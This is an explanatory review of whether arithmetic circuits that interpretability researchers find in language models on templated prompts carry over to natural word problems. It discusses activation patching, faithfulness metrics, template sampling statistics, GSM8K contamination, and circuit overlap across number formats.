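# Do mechanisms found on templated math problems carry over to natural ones?

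## Templates, circuits and external validity

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a neural network compute its outputs. Arithmetic is a standard test case because a sum has one right answer, a short script can generate thousands of sums, and language models get many of them right even though their basic training task is only to predict the next piece of text. Since 2023, researchers have found small groups of components in these models that seem to carry out addition or subtraction, and have described what some of these components do.

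Most of that work relies on templates, which are fixed texts with slots for numbers, names or objects. Filling the slots produces an instance. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models compute sums and check them, uses templates in which a person owns some objects and gets more, with slots for the person, the object, the verb and both numbers. A natural problem is a single item that someone with a real question, about money or cookies for example, writes in their own words. It is an open question whether models also use the mechanisms found on templated problems to solve natural ones.

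### One sum, six kinds of text

Take 48 + 24. Each text in the table calls for that sum, and the texts become more natural from top to bottom.

| Level | A text that calls for 48 + 24 | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sum | 48+24= | An expression and nothing else |
| Verbal sum | The sum of 48 and 24 is | A fixed phrase with two slots |
| Word problem from one template | John has 48 cookies. Jane has 24 cookies. Together they have | A fixed story with two slots |
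| Word problems from many templates | A gardener plants 48 tulips before lunch and 24 after it. How many tulips is that? | One of many stories, each with slots |
| Templated benchmark | Maria sold clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. What was her total? | A human-written item whose names and numbers have become slots |
| Human-written benchmark item | Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May; the question asks for the total | A person, who wrote it once |

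*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts like those at the top of the table, such as "226-68=". *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) puts two-number sums into six question templates, such as "How much is X plus Y?" The cookie story and the verbal sum in the table come from *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025). The problems in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) are more varied. The researchers had a language model write 1,200 templates with different scenarios, verbs and sentence structures, and generated 3,600 problems of one or two steps from them.

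The clips problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem was kept only if their answers matched. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that share a linguistic template or differ only in surface detail, a fault they saw in many earlier collections. GSM8K therefore belongs in the bottom row. Its problems are harder as well as more natural. In the clips problem, the text doesn't give the number 24, so a solver has to halve 48 to get it before adding.

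SVAMP is harder to classify as templated or natural. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, took 100 seed problems from an older collection, each solvable with a single operation, and worked with colleagues to rewrite them by hand in nine ways, producing 1,000 problems. One kind of rewrite changes only the question. For example, if Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5 and Jack gives Mary 3, the question may ask how many pens Jack ends up with or how many Mary does. Other kinds add an irrelevant number, reverse the operation, or reorder the phrases. The problems average 1.24 operations with a maximum of two, so roughly a quarter need a second operation, although people often describe SVAMP as one-step. SVAMP belongs with the human-written benchmarks because people wrote every item instead of using a program to fill slots. It is still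 a weaker sample of natural text than GSM8K because its 1,000 problems come from 100 seeds.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) deliberately reintroduces templates. It takes 100 questions from the GSM8K test set and turns the names and numbers into variables. Each variable has a range close to the original values, and further conditions keep the answer sensible. In a template like the clips problem, for example, the April figure would have to be even. Each template yielded 50 instances, for a total of 5,000 problems, and models tended to score lower on these than on the originals. A reader could easily mistake a single GSM-Symbolic question for one from GSM8K, but all 50 instances of a template share the same story and sequence of operations, so a researcher who averages over them is still studying only one kind of problem.

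Labels in this literature obscure these differences. The "math word problem" condition of Mamidanna and colleagues consists of two templates, the cookie story for addition and a companion story for subtraction. Cheng and colleagues measure accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP, but study the models' internals only on their generated problems. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, write that their findings hold on "real, multi-step problems such as those in GSM8K", but take most of their measurements on GSM-Symbolic and its variants, with a replication on SVAMP. Some studies cover several levels. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares expressions in digits, the same kind of expression in number words, and problems from GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K questions.

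### Where a model does the sum

The language models in these studies are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a number. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so "48+24=" becomes four tokens, not counting the start marker. Researchers like such models because each number takes up only one token position. The Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits, which makes some of the methods below harder to apply.

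For each token the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Stolfo and colleagues write the update at token position *t* and layer *l* as

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* is what the attention heads add and *m* is what the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds. An attention head takes information from the current and earlier positions and writes some of it into the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, well over ten thousand per layer in Llama-3-8B. Each neuron takes a value that depends on the current residual stream, and that value scales a fixed vector belonging to the neuron; the MLP's output is the sum of all these scaled vectors. A neuron that is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180,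 say, can raise the scores of the numbers in that range.

After the final layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, using only the residual stream at the last position (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). For "48+24=", that position is the equals sign, so information about 48 and 24 must reach it through attention before it can affect the answer. Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-J, an older open model, attention in layers 11 to 18 carries the numbers to the last token, and MLPs around layer 20 produce the result there. In principle, the sum could instead be computed at the position of the token 24, since the 48 and the plus sign come before it.

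The last token is different in other texts. The cookie story ends with the word "have", and a benchmark item ends with a question mark or an instruction about the answer format. A model that uses chain of thought, writing intermediate steps before its answer, will probably write "48+24=" while solving the clips problem. Its last token is then an equals sign again, but with a whole story before it.

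### Patching one sum into another

The main tool for finding out which components matter is activation patching. An activation is the output of some component during a particular run, and patching means replacing it with the output the same component had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general recipe. For a pair of sums it goes like this:

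1. Run the model on "48+24=" (the clean prompt, answer 72) and store every activation.
2. Run it on "11+7=" (the corrupted prompt, answer 18) and record the logits of 72 and 18.
3. Run "11+7=" again, but overwrite one activation, for example the output of the layer-18 MLP at the equals sign, with the stored one from "48+24=". Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. See how far the output has moved from 18 towards 72.
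5. Repeat for every other component and position.

Both prompts have four tokens, so the positions line up. Cheng and colleagues score step 4 with the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. Suppose this difference is 8 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered (0 − (−8)) / (8 − (−8)) = 0.5 of the distance between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means patching the component made no difference, and a score of 1 means patching it alone restored the clean result.

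The choice of prompt pair determines which components such an experiment can find. Both prompts above are additions in the same format, so a component that only detects addition has much the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes little. To find the components that handle the operation, Stolfo and colleagues kept the numbers and replaced "sum" with "product". They also compared pairs with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching the late MLPs had a large effect when the results differed and a much smaller one when they agreed, while the attention layers had a similar effect in both cases. This is good evidence that the MLPs carry the result and attention carries the numbers. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that patching results depend on a distribution of prompts and do not describe the model's behavior outside it.

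The direction of patching also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for that answer. The two tests can disagree. Suppose one attention head brings the first number to the equals sign and another head brings the second. Restoring only one of them in the "11+7=" run, say the first, gives the later layers 48 and 7, which will not produce 72, so neither head looks sufficient. Corrupting either head in the clean run spoils the answer, so both look necessary. Backup components produce the opposite pattern, because if two heads can each do the job alone, restoring either is enough and corrupting either does little harm.

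Activation patching is slow. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads and one MLP each, or 1,056 components; over four positions that makes 4,224 patched runs for one pair of prompts, before anyone looks at single neurons. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when an activation changes a little, and a single backward pass through the model gives it for all activations at once. The estimate for each component is then

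effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

Attribution patching needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes. It loses accuracy because it treats the model as linear between the two activations. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between components and found only a weak relation, with an R² of 0.27. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known causes of error, including effects that cancel each other out. Later variants improve accuracy by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. A result that rests on attribution patching alone deserves some caution, and careful authors repeat the important part with real patching.

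### From components to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers think carries out a given task. They usually choose the components with the largest patching effects. To check the circuit, they need to switch off every component outside it. Setting those components' activations to zero is crude, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. Researchers more often use mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a set of prompts.

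Nikankin and colleagues average over all their arithmetic prompts, position by position, which removes what differs between the prompts and keeps what they share. The average at the equals sign therefore contains nothing about 48 or 24, but it still reflects that the text is a short calculation whose result comes next. A component that only detects this situation can be left out of the circuit without harm, because its average output is already correct. On a word problem, where recognizing the situation is a large part of finding the answer, leaving out such a component could make the circuit fail.

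Faithfulness is the usual measure of how well a circuit does when the rest of the model is ablated, and researchers use the word for two different quantities. The first is the share of a gap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and Nikankin and colleagues both compute

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

If the full model scores 0.95 on some measure, the model with every component ablated scores 0.35 and the circuit scores 0.80, then faithfulness is (0.80 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.75. The subtraction removes the credit a model gets even with every component ablated. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B has an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four operations. The underlying score is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit. A right answer ranked second can still score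 high, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit answers 96 percent of the problems correctly.

Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy on the prompts that the full model gets right, with no baseline subtracted. If the numbers above are accuracies on 1,000 prompts, and the circuit solves only sums that the full model also solves, then the circuit gets 800 of the model's 950 right. Its faithfulness is 0.84, compared with 0.75 under the first definition. The fully ablated model scores 0 under the first definition and 0.37 under the second. Faithfulness figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term. Even under a single definition, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that faithfulness on a task about names in a sentence depended on the kind of ablation and on the number of prompts averaged.

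High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient on the prompts tested. To test whether it is also necessary, researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model then does about as badly as it does with everything ablated, the circuit is complete. If it still gives right answers, the model has another way to reach them.

Researchers test what information is present at a given point in a model by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to read some quantity from the activations there. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama-3-8B, with the possible answers as its categories. The probes could recover the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward, which fits the patching results. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Beckmann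 and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on philosophical work that counts an internal state as a representation only if it also plays a causal role in the behavior. Patching can provide evidence of that role. A probe can also pick up regularities of its training prompts, so one that works on bare sums may fail on other text even if the model handles both in the same way.

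### External validity

External validity, a term common in the human sciences, is the degree to which a finding holds outside the materials and conditions in which researchers obtained it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, recalls that cognitive science has long drawn too many of its subjects from English speakers in Western, industrialized countries, which threatens claims about people in general. A study of bare sums has the same problem with its prompts, which are a sample from a population of texts that researchers often leave unspecified.

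For arithmetic mechanisms, external validity covers three questions. One is whether the circuit for "48+24=" also produces the answer when the same sum is written in words or appears in a story about cookies. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of wording by using identical sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. Circuits may not carry over even when the change is small. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on variants of a single task, such as active and passive versions of the same sentence, and fewer than half of the pairs passed.

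A second question is whether the same circuit matters for other types of problem. A circuit may handle any phrasing of a two-number addition and still play little part in a problem that takes five steps, contains an irrelevant number, or leaves a needed quantity unstated. The third question is whether the finding holds in other models. Trott asks what would justify applying a claim about one model to another with a different architecture, different training data, or only a different random initialization, and in what sense two models could have "the same" circuit.

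This section covers the first two questions, which concern wordings and problem types within a given model. Transfer tests address these questions by taking a mechanism found on one kind of text and checking it on another. Going from "48+24=" to the cookie story changes the wording but keeps the calculation. Going from "48+24=" to Natalia's clips changes the wording and adds a step, so if a mechanism fails there, the failure alone does not show whether the English or the extra step was responsible.

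## Why a mechanism found on templates may not be the one used on natural problems

A circuit found on bare sums may accurately explain how a model solves bare sums. But researchers choose such prompts to keep experiments controlled, and most of the choices that keep them controlled also remove some of the work that an ordinary problem requires.

### What a template makes easy

In sums written like "48+24=", the numbers are always in the first and third positions. Two attention heads could copy both to the equals sign by fetching the tokens one and three places back, whatever those tokens are. Such heads would be little help in the clips problem, where 48 is in the middle of a sentence and 24 doesn't appear. A study of bare sums can't distinguish a head that attends to numbers from one that attends to the token three places back.

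The tools push researchers towards prompts with fixed token positions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, requires both prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, because gradient-based methods subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by labelling stretches of text by their role, so that examples of different lengths can still line up. This works as long as the examples share the same roles, which is true of two-number sums but much less true of GSM8K.

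The plus sign also specifies which operation to use. In a story problem, the model has to infer the operation from words like "together" or "half as many", and a study whose prompts never require this can't reveal the mechanism for it. Human-written problems don't always require it either. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025), a review from the standpoint of mathematics education, cites a 2021 study by Patel and colleagues of two older collections. With the question deleted, the models of the time still answered 60 to 80 percent of the problems correctly, because the story alone indicated the operation.

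Most circuit studies use problems whose answers fit in one token, which limits both the sums and the models they can study. To answer 48 + 24, a model that splits numbers into digits has to write the 7 of 72 before the 2, so it must account for the carry from 8 + 4 before it writes the last digit. A circuit found in a model that writes 72 as one token doesn't have to work out the carry first. Natural problems also contain prices, percentages and fractions, which templates with two small whole numbers leave out.

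Circuit studies usually read the answer from the next token, while benchmark scores nearly always come from models that write out their steps. Writing out steps could make the bare-sum circuit more likely to carry over, because the model may use it after writing "48+24=". But the circuit doesn't describe the earlier computation that selects which sum to write.

Finally, researchers tend to keep only the problems that the model gets right, which hides whether a circuit also reproduces the model's errors. Mamidanna and colleagues, for example, score their circuits on those problems alone. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured error reproduction, mainly on a sentence-completion task in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. Under mean ablation, the circuits tested agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts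 it got right, but reproduced only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. The best-known circuit for this task, worked out by hand in earlier research, had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15 percent of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 attention-head outputs, each at a particular position, error reproduction on new prompts rose from 14 to 75 percent, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a point.

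Some of this gap arises because models often err on close calls, where any small disturbance can flip the answer. Comparing right and wrong answers with equally narrow margins shrank the gap on several other tasks, but it persisted on the names task. The model made only seven errors on the addition test set, too few to analyze. This lack of evidence is a concern for transfer because a small open model gets many GSM8K problems wrong, and a circuit selected and scored on correct answers may not explain those errors.

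### Components that never change

Patching misses components that are equally active in the two prompts being compared, so within a single template these components look unimportant, no matter how much the answer depends on them.

Suppose a model solves the cookie story with the help of a component C, which reads the word "Together" and takes the value 1 when the text calls for addition and 0 when it calls for subtraction. The rest of the model then computes

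answer = first number + (2C − 1) · second number

With 48 and 24, C = 1 gives 72 and C = 0 gives 24, so the model needs C.

| What the researcher does to C in the 48-and-24 addition story | Value of C | Output | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 72 | |
| Patches it from the same story with 11 and 7 | 1 | 72 | No effect |
| Replaces it with its mean over 1,000 instances of the story | 1 | 72 | No effect |
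| Patches it from a subtraction story with the same numbers | 0 | 24 | Decisive |
| Replaces it with its mean over additions and subtractions in equal parts | 0.5 | 48 | Large effect |

Attribution patching also misses C, because the two activations differ by 1 − 1 = 0, which makes the estimate 0 whatever the gradient is. More instances of the cookie story would not help, because the mean over a million of them is still 1.

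A researcher who works within this template will therefore leave C out of the circuit, hold it at its mean of 1, and measure perfect faithfulness. On the subtraction story, C is still held at 1, and the circuit answers 72 where the model answers 24. The model uses the same parts in both stories, but because the circuit lacks one of them, it looks as if the model has switched to a different mechanism. So when a circuit fails to transfer, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the model uses a different mechanism or the circuit is missing part of the same one.

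In real models the constancy is sometimes exact and sometimes approximate. A transformer's activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. From that token on, almost any activation can depend on the numbers. A component like C would then show a small effect instead of none, and could easily fall below the threshold for inclusion.

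Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from factual recall. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that deal with the person. It misses any that detect that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. They advise using narrow differences to search for components, then confirming the circuit on a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. For arithmetic, that would mean varying the operation (as Stolfo and colleagues did) and the wording as well as the numbers. Even in a wide set, some things stay the same, such as every prompt being a short math problem.

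### A thousand instances of one wording

Templates also make a sample look larger than it is. A thousand instances of the cookie story cover many number pairs but only one wording. Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy (Clark, 1973). A researcher finds an effect with a few words or sentences and reports it as a fact about language, although other words might not have shown it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) raises the same objection to the way people analyze templated math benchmarks.

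Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such a sample holds. With *k* templates, *m* instances of each, and a within-template correlation ρ, the effective number of independent problems is

n = k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The denominator is the design effect. The correlation ρ is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between templates. If ρ is 0, results from instances of one template are no more alike than results from any two problems, and each instance counts in full. If ρ is 1, all instances of a template give the same result, and only the number of templates counts.

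If a dataset has 75 templates with 16 instances each, and the correlation ρ between results on instances of the same template is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 · 0.5 = 8.5. The 1,200 problems then give about as much information as 1,200 / 8.5 ≈ 141 independent ones. If a model or circuit gets 80 percent of the problems right, the margin of error is ±6.6 points, rather than the ±2.3 points calculated by treating all 1,200 problems as independent.

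Generating more instances from the same templates hardly helps. As *m* grows, the effective number of problems approaches *k*/ρ, which is 150 here, so increasing the total from 1,200 to a hundred thousand would raise the effective number by only nine. Writing more templates helps more, since 1,200 problems made from 150 templates with 8 instances each have an effective number of 267. With a single template, a researcher can't estimate ρ, because there is no second wording to compare with. The value of 0.5 for ρ is only an illustration. The real correlation depends on what the study measures, and may well be lower or higher for a patching effect than for accuracy.

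### What natural problems lack

One reason researchers don't simply run their experiments on GSM8K is that patching requires pairing every problem with a second one that matches it in everything except the feature under study. Before searching for a circuit, *CircuitKIT* checks, among other things, whether a dataset's paired prompts align, whether the answer is a single token and whether the model is right often enough. One of its registered datasets, a test of instruction following, can't be used for finding circuits because its items have no natural contrasting pair.

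The clips problem shows how hard it is to write a partner. Replacing 48 with 50 also changes the halved number and the total, so an experiment can't easily show which change moved the output. Replacing "half" with "twice" keeps the wording matched but changes the operation in the second step. A researcher who does find a good partner has turned the problem into a template with two instances, so the method itself requires some use of templates.

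Templates also separate causes, since the cookie story keeps the numbers of "48+24=" and changes only the wording.

The other reason is that a model may have memorized the natural problems. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and some models have probably seen its test problems in training. A model that recalls an answer or the steps of a published solution may not be using its usual arithmetic mechanism. In that case, a freshly generated problem is better evidence of how the model normally does arithmetic than a human-written one.

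### GSM-Symbolic, GSM1k and what came after

Two papers from 2024 tried to measure how much of models' success on GSM8K came from memorization. In one, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on GSM-Symbolic, dividing the problems into 50 sets, each with one instance of every template. Scores varied considerably between sets, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was on the high side of this spread, as it would be if those questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

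The result that drew the most attention came from another variant, which adds one irrelevant clause to each problem. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percent, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used no templates. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K in number of steps and size of answer. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about four problems of either kind. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse on the new problems, and the largest drops for any model were around 8 percent. Models that assigned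 higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. The frontier models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems.

So the models that had probably seen the test could still do the arithmetic on problems they hadn't seen. *Excess Separability* (2026), a proposal for detecting contamination from a model's activations, adds that such a gap could also come from imperfect matching, or from a model adapting to GSM8K's surface conventions without memorizing any item. We can't tell from accuracy whether memorization or one of these other causes produced the gap.

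Later work has considerably weakened the case from GSM-Symbolic. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and only 8 showed a significant change between originals and variants. Contrary to what the 2024 paper had reported, the numbers in the variants were also somewhat larger than in the originals. After the researchers accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models, so some of the failures may be plain arithmetic errors. Llama-3-8B, which is popular in circuit studies, was among the 8, but its change stopped being significant when the researchers reformatted the worked examples in the prompt.

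*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never published, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by a language model, which produced much the same drop as in 2024. A second model then removed every clause that might reasonably affect the answer. With the remaining 117, the drop was between 0 and 2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The sample is small, but large enough to show a catastrophic drop.

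Memorization is still a concern for the small open models that interpretability researchers use. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measures the share of problems on which seeing other examples from the same dataset makes a model less confident, a sign that it had already seen the text. On GSM8K, that share ranged from 21 percent for Gemma-2-2B to 78 percent for Falcon3-3B, but it was 0 for a version with the same wording and numbers and new definitions of the arithmetic operators. The paper takes this as confirmation that the original text had leaked. However, examples that demonstrate an unfamiliar operator would raise a model's confidence even without a leak, which makes the comparison less conclusive. The scores for two synthetic datasets, all below 10 percent, support the paper's conclusion better.

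Neither kind of new problem solves the difficulty for circuit research. Problems made from a GSM-Symbolic template have new numbers, but their stories come from the published test, so a model may still recognize the story and recall the steps. Zhang and colleagues object to number swapping in general because it covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. Their own GSM1k avoided the recognition problem while it stayed private, but they promised to release it by June 2025, and it has no matched pairs.

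### "Real benchmark problems"

Papers often present results on GSM8K as results on real problems, but GSM8K is now too easy to test current frontier models well. Strohmaier and colleagues tested models on a random sample of 100 GSM8K problems, with five attempts at each. OpenAI's o3 was right 98.6 percent of the time, and GPT-5, from August 2025, was right 98.0 percent of the time. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* suggests FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, as a better measure of reasoning. By the autumn of 2026, the best model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier as well.

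GSM8K is still hard enough to be informative about an open-weight 8-billion-parameter model. But a successful transfer to GSM8K shows only that a mechanism matters in a small model on problems near the limit of its ability. It doesn't show that frontier models solve grade-school problems the same way, let alone that they use the mechanism for the mathematics people now bring to them.

Of the 213 studies that Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed, 146 used GSM8K, whose problems they describe as arithmetic dressed up in a story. In their sample, 95 of 100 could be solved by applying operations to the given numbers without considering the situation. They contrast these with problems like this one: Steve has 4 planks of 2.5 meters each, so how many 1-meter planks can he saw from them? Dividing the total length gives 10, but the answer is 8, because two half-meter ends don't make a plank. On a set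 of 39 problems, nearly all with a catch of this kind or no sensible answer, GPT-5 gave an acceptable response 80 percent of the time. The review concludes that language models skip the situation and translate text directly into a calculation, but answers alone can't establish that claim about mechanism. GSM8K problems are natural only in that a person wrote each one. They were written as test questions, and someone who wanted to know how much wood to buy would word the question differently.

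### What it would mean for a mechanism to carry over

A researcher who compares the circuit a model uses on bare sums with the one it uses on story problems needs a criterion for calling them the same. Trott has worked out an answer to a related question, when two models have the same circuit. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott, 2025), a plain-language version of that answer, gives the example of a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in a small model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we shouldn't expect heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 to do this job in another model. For the finding to tell us anything about other models, it has to be restated in terms that could hold for them.

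Trott proposes five such terms, or axes of correspondence, which concern models. Trott mentions only in a footnote that prompts could be another source of variation. The right-hand column below adapts the axes to two wordings in a single model.

| Axis | Question about two models | Question about two wordings in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the components do the same job? | The same question |
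| Positional | Do they sit at a similar depth? | Stricter: are they the very same heads and neurons? |
| Relational | Do they connect to other components in similar ways? | The same question |
| Developmental | Do they emerge at a similar stage of training? | Useful only with saved checkpoints: does skill on both wordings emerge together? |
| Configurational | Do they occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space? | The weights are identical, so only activations can differ |

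Comparing mechanisms across wordings is in some ways easier than comparing them across models. Within one model, head 2 of layer 4 is the same component whatever the prompt, so a researcher can compare components directly. But when the texts differ in length, the researcher must also work out which token positions correspond, a problem that doesn't arise when two models read the same text.

Trott's own experiment shows that a mechanism can be consistent on one axis but not on another. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of the Pythia models, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads emerged at very similar times, around the thousandth training step, but not reliably in the same layers. They behaved much the same on all ten of the English stories used as test text. This is slight evidence that a mechanism can hold across different wordings,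 though it comes from about the simplest mechanism a transformer can have. Trott tested only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

Of the five axes, Trott regards only the functional one as strictly necessary. This matters when the same task can be worded in different ways. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small has to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence's template, and the two groups shared almost no connections. Wu et al. infer that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can be worded in countless ways.

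Circuits that differ in structure may still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but each worked about as well on the other tokens as on the ones it was extracted from. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99 percent of the performance. The search had picked different subsets of a highly redundant network. As a check, they trained small transformers that did use two separate mechanisms, and the same tests detected the difference.

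The two studies are compatible because changing the template is a bigger change than changing the vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also describe a difference in function, where a patch based on one sentence's circuit was meant to favor plural verbs but favored singular verbs in another sentence. But low overlap between the circuit for "48+24=" and the circuit for the cookie story would not by itself show that the model adds in two ways. Showing that would also require testing each circuit on the other's text.

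## How far circuits overlap when the same sum is worded differently

The least demanding test of a circuit found on bare sums is to change only the wording of the sum. If the circuit for "48+24=" is not used for "forty-eight plus twenty-four equals", it is unlikely to explain how a model solves the cookie story, let alone the clips problem. Researchers have tried spelling the numbers out and leaving them as digits inside an English question, with quite different results.

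### The same sums in digits and in three languages

De Varda and colleagues tested 13 open models on 2,000 generated additions and subtractions, each written in digits and spelled out in English, Spanish and Italian. The phrasing never varies within a language, so each language amounts to a single template. Half of the problems have two numbers and half have three, all with two or three digits, and half of the problems need a carry. The models come from six families and have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and each prompt includes one solved example in the same format.

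Models do far worse when numbers are written as words instead of digits. Median accuracy is 87.4 percent with digits, 36.4 percent with English words, 17.9 percent with Spanish words and 6.8 percent with Italian words, and the order is the same for every model.

Low accuracy is awkward for patching, which normally measures what raises the score of the right answer. In a model that gets 7 percent of the Italian sums right, that would pick out components that could produce the right answer and miss the ones behind the answer the model gives. De Varda and colleagues therefore work from the model's own answers, right or wrong. For 48 + 24 the procedure goes like this:

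1. Run the model on "48+24=" and on the same sum with its sign flipped, "48-24=". Record both answers, say 72 and 24.
2. For any prompt *z*, measure how strongly the model prefers the first answer to the second: m(z) = log P(72 | z) − log P(24 | z).
3. Rescale this preference so that it equals 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one.
4. For each neuron, use attribution patching to estimate how far the preference on the flipped prompt would rise if that neuron took its value from the original prompt.

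Suppose m is 6 on the original prompt and −4 on the flipped one. If patching a neuron would raise m from −4 to −3.8, the rescaled preference would rise from 0 to 0.02, so the neuron's score is 0.02. If the model had answered 62 and 34, the same steps would have found the neurons behind those wrong answers.

The researchers score only MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt, which leaves out the attention heads that carry the numbers there. The two prompts in each item have the same numbers but different signs, so a neuron that responds to 48 in the same way under plus and minus scores 0. The researchers drop items if the two prompts differ in token length or if the model gives the same answer with either sign. They average each neuron's score over the remaining items and take the top 1 percent of neurons as the circuit for that format. They don't ablate the rest of the model to test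 whether these neurons can do the sums alone, so "circuit" has a weaker meaning here than in studies that report faithfulness.

### Counting shared neurons

To compare two circuits, de Varda and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In a model with 100,000 neurons, each circuit has 1,000. If the digit circuit and the English circuit share 250 neurons, then 1,000 + 1,000 − 250 = 1,750 neurons belong to at least one of them, and J is 250 / 1,750 ≈ 0.143. J is easily misread as the fraction of each circuit that is shared, which here is a quarter. For two circuits of equal size, that fraction is 2J / (1 + J).

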